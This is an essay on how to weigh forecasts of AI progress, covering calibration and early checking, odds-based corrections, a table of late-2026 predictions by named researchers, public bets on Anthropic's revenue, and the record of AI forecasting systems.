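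Forecasts of AI progress look too slow partly because people check them early. Suppose forecasters consider 30 milestones in 2024 and give each a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2034. If they are perfectly calibrated, about three milestones arrive by the end of 2026. Those three look like bad misses, eight years too late, while the other 27 can't yet count in the forecasters' favour. The median forecast of 2054 for a solution to a famous maths problem is evidence of this kind. Questions with a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2025, avoid this problem, and they still show that many forecasters underestimated progress.

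A sounder correction would multiply the group's odds by a factor based on its record. If events that a group called 10% likely have happened 25% of the time, its odds were too low by a factor of three (1 to 9 instead of 1 to 3), and its next 10% forecast on the same kind of question should be treated as 25%. Estimating that factor takes dozens of reasonably independent questions, and AI forecasting has few. Even a good estimate would fail if the pace of AI progress changed. People will trust a rule learned during an acceleration most just as the acceleration ends, much as Russell's chicken was most confident of being fed just before the farmer killed it.

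### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Several well-known people made forecasts in the autumn of 2026 that sound alike. Written out, they concern different things:

| Forecaster | Milestone | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65%, provisional |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None given |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given |
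| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | Before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Ege Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year | One in three |

Legg and Hassabis co-founded the company that is now Google DeepMind. Legg's 65% figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks that people typically can, which is a much lower bar than outperforming every expert. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis proposes a harder test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Earlier in 2026 Hassabis said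 AGI was three to five years away, and in October he said two to three.

Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, changed position faster. Within about three months, Patel's forecast of how long AI will take to match the best human AI researchers fell from at least most of a decade to a couple of years or less (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The main argument is based on mathematics, where AI solved famous problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from distant fields, without any sign that it could invent new theories. Patel thinks AI research rewards the same strengths, because companies want whatever makes training work better and don't much care about the theory.

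This is a causal argument, so people can dispute it on its merits. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts that models will be superhuman at some of the engineering within a few years, but expects this to make experiments much easier without producing models that are dramatically different in nature. Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, raises a related objection in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He doubts that better AI researchers could keep making rapid progress with fixed computing power, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040.

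To apply the odds method, take Patel's milestone, AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030, and a baseline of 30%. The likelihood ratios below are rough guesses:

- **Hassabis and Legg.** Leaders of AI companies gain investment and recruits when people expect fast progress, so they might well say "soon" either way. If they would do so in 90% of cases where the milestone follows and 75% where it doesn't, the ratio is 1.2. They work for the same company and see the same models, so they count once.
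- **Patel.** A recent convert would normally deserve a higher ratio than a lifelong believer. But Patel relies on METR's report and the results in mathematics, which a sensible baseline already includes. That suggests 1.2 again.
- **Erdil.** He works at a company that profits from optimism and is still doubtful. If someone like him would be doubtful in 45% of cases where the milestone follows and 75% where it doesn't, the ratio is 0.6.

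The four ratios multiply to about 0.86, which lowers the estimate from 30% to 27%. A reader who treated the first three people as independent, gave each a ratio of 1.6 and overlooked Erdil would arrive at 64%. The baseline matters more than any of the forecasts. With a baseline of 60%, the same four forecasts lead to 56%. It is therefore more useful to examine the evidence for the trend than to decide whom to trust.

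People with ties to AI companies sometimes argue against those companies' interests. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, yet he says in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. A forecast deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Sceptics have incentives too, since a person known for calling AI overhyped could lose their audience by changing their view, as could a group known for predicting superintelligence.

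Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question, so the outcome will be a weak test of both forecasts. Taking Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, the evidence would favour him by a ratio of 2.5 if the event happens before 2029, and would favour Erdil by 1.6 if it doesn't. Erdil also expects several other advances by the end of 2027, including an AI that can beat any video game on Steam and one that can control a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those predictions can be checked sooner and more easily than one about superintelligence.

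### Public bets

A bet makes it costly to exaggerate. Someone who says an event is 90% likely should be happy to stake $5 against $1 on it, because they would expect to win $0.40 on average. Accepting the bet is some evidence that they meant the 90%. Refusing doesn't prove that they didn't, since people have other reasons not to gamble. At even odds, accepting shows only that a person thinks the chance is above 50%.

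During the May 2026 argument over Anthropic's revenue, one critic offered to bet that annualised revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. Anthropic's average growth since 2023 implied that figure for that date. The loser would give a nominal sum, such as $20, to a charity of the winner's choice. The critic also offered to bet that revenue wouldn't reach $125 billion by the end of 2026.

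Both thresholds turned out to be well chosen. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion. From the middle of that quarter, it would have to grow by about 50% a quarter to reach $125 billion by the end of the year, and by about 41% a quarter to reach $200 billion by June. If growth stayed at the third quarter's 47%, the critic would narrowly win the shorter bet and lose the longer one. Growth had been slowing, which improves the critic's chances on both.

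Neither result would settle the original argument, because the bet is about whether an exact growth rate lasts another year, and few of the critic's opponents had claimed it would. The critic would win the bet if revenue were $180 billion, even though that is six times the figure from which the argument began. A $20 stake is also weak evidence of anyone's confidence.

Bets are least useful for the most important forecasts. Money tied up in a bet until 2040 could have earned interest elsewhere, and a person who expects AI to wipe out humanity, or to make everyone rich, has little reason to care about a payout afterwards. One solution is for the sceptic to pay first and for the other person to repay a larger sum if the event hasn't happened by the agreed date.

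### AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they can answer far more questions than a person can. They are usually ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through research and calculation. According to Alexander, by November 2026 they matched or beat the best human forecasters on conventional questions.

Luck is much easier to rule out when forecasters have answered many questions. Over 10,000 independent questions, chance typically shifts the difference between two forecasters' average scores by only a tenth as much as it does over 100. Questions from the same few months aren't fully independent, but an AI can still build in weeks a record that would take a person years.

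Some of the evidence for AI forecasters still calls for caution. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), the founder of one company says its AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. Another company reported beating the stock market by 25%. Founders whose AI lost money would have been less likely to talk about it at a conference. Public contests that score every entrant, such as those on Metaculus, are better evidence.

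Alexander also asked how likely it was that Americans would get half as many respiratory infections by 2040. One AI spent five minutes and $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. A rival company's AI answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy, because all three could have relied on the same published research, and nobody can score the answers for fourteen years. The human tournament found no link between short-run accuracy and views about the distant future, and there is no comparable result yet for AI.

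About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs also did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Experts expect AIs to improve gradually at these. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which they can't do with an election. Many forecasts about AI are conditional, including every date that assumes no deliberate slowdown.

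AI forecasters have done no better than people at predicting AI progress. Both gave a 5% forecast for a Millennium problem, which has a Brier score of 0.90. An AI forecaster's excellent record on elections and share prices is therefore a poor guide to how much weight its next forecast about AI should get. The likelihood ratio can come only from its record on AI questions.
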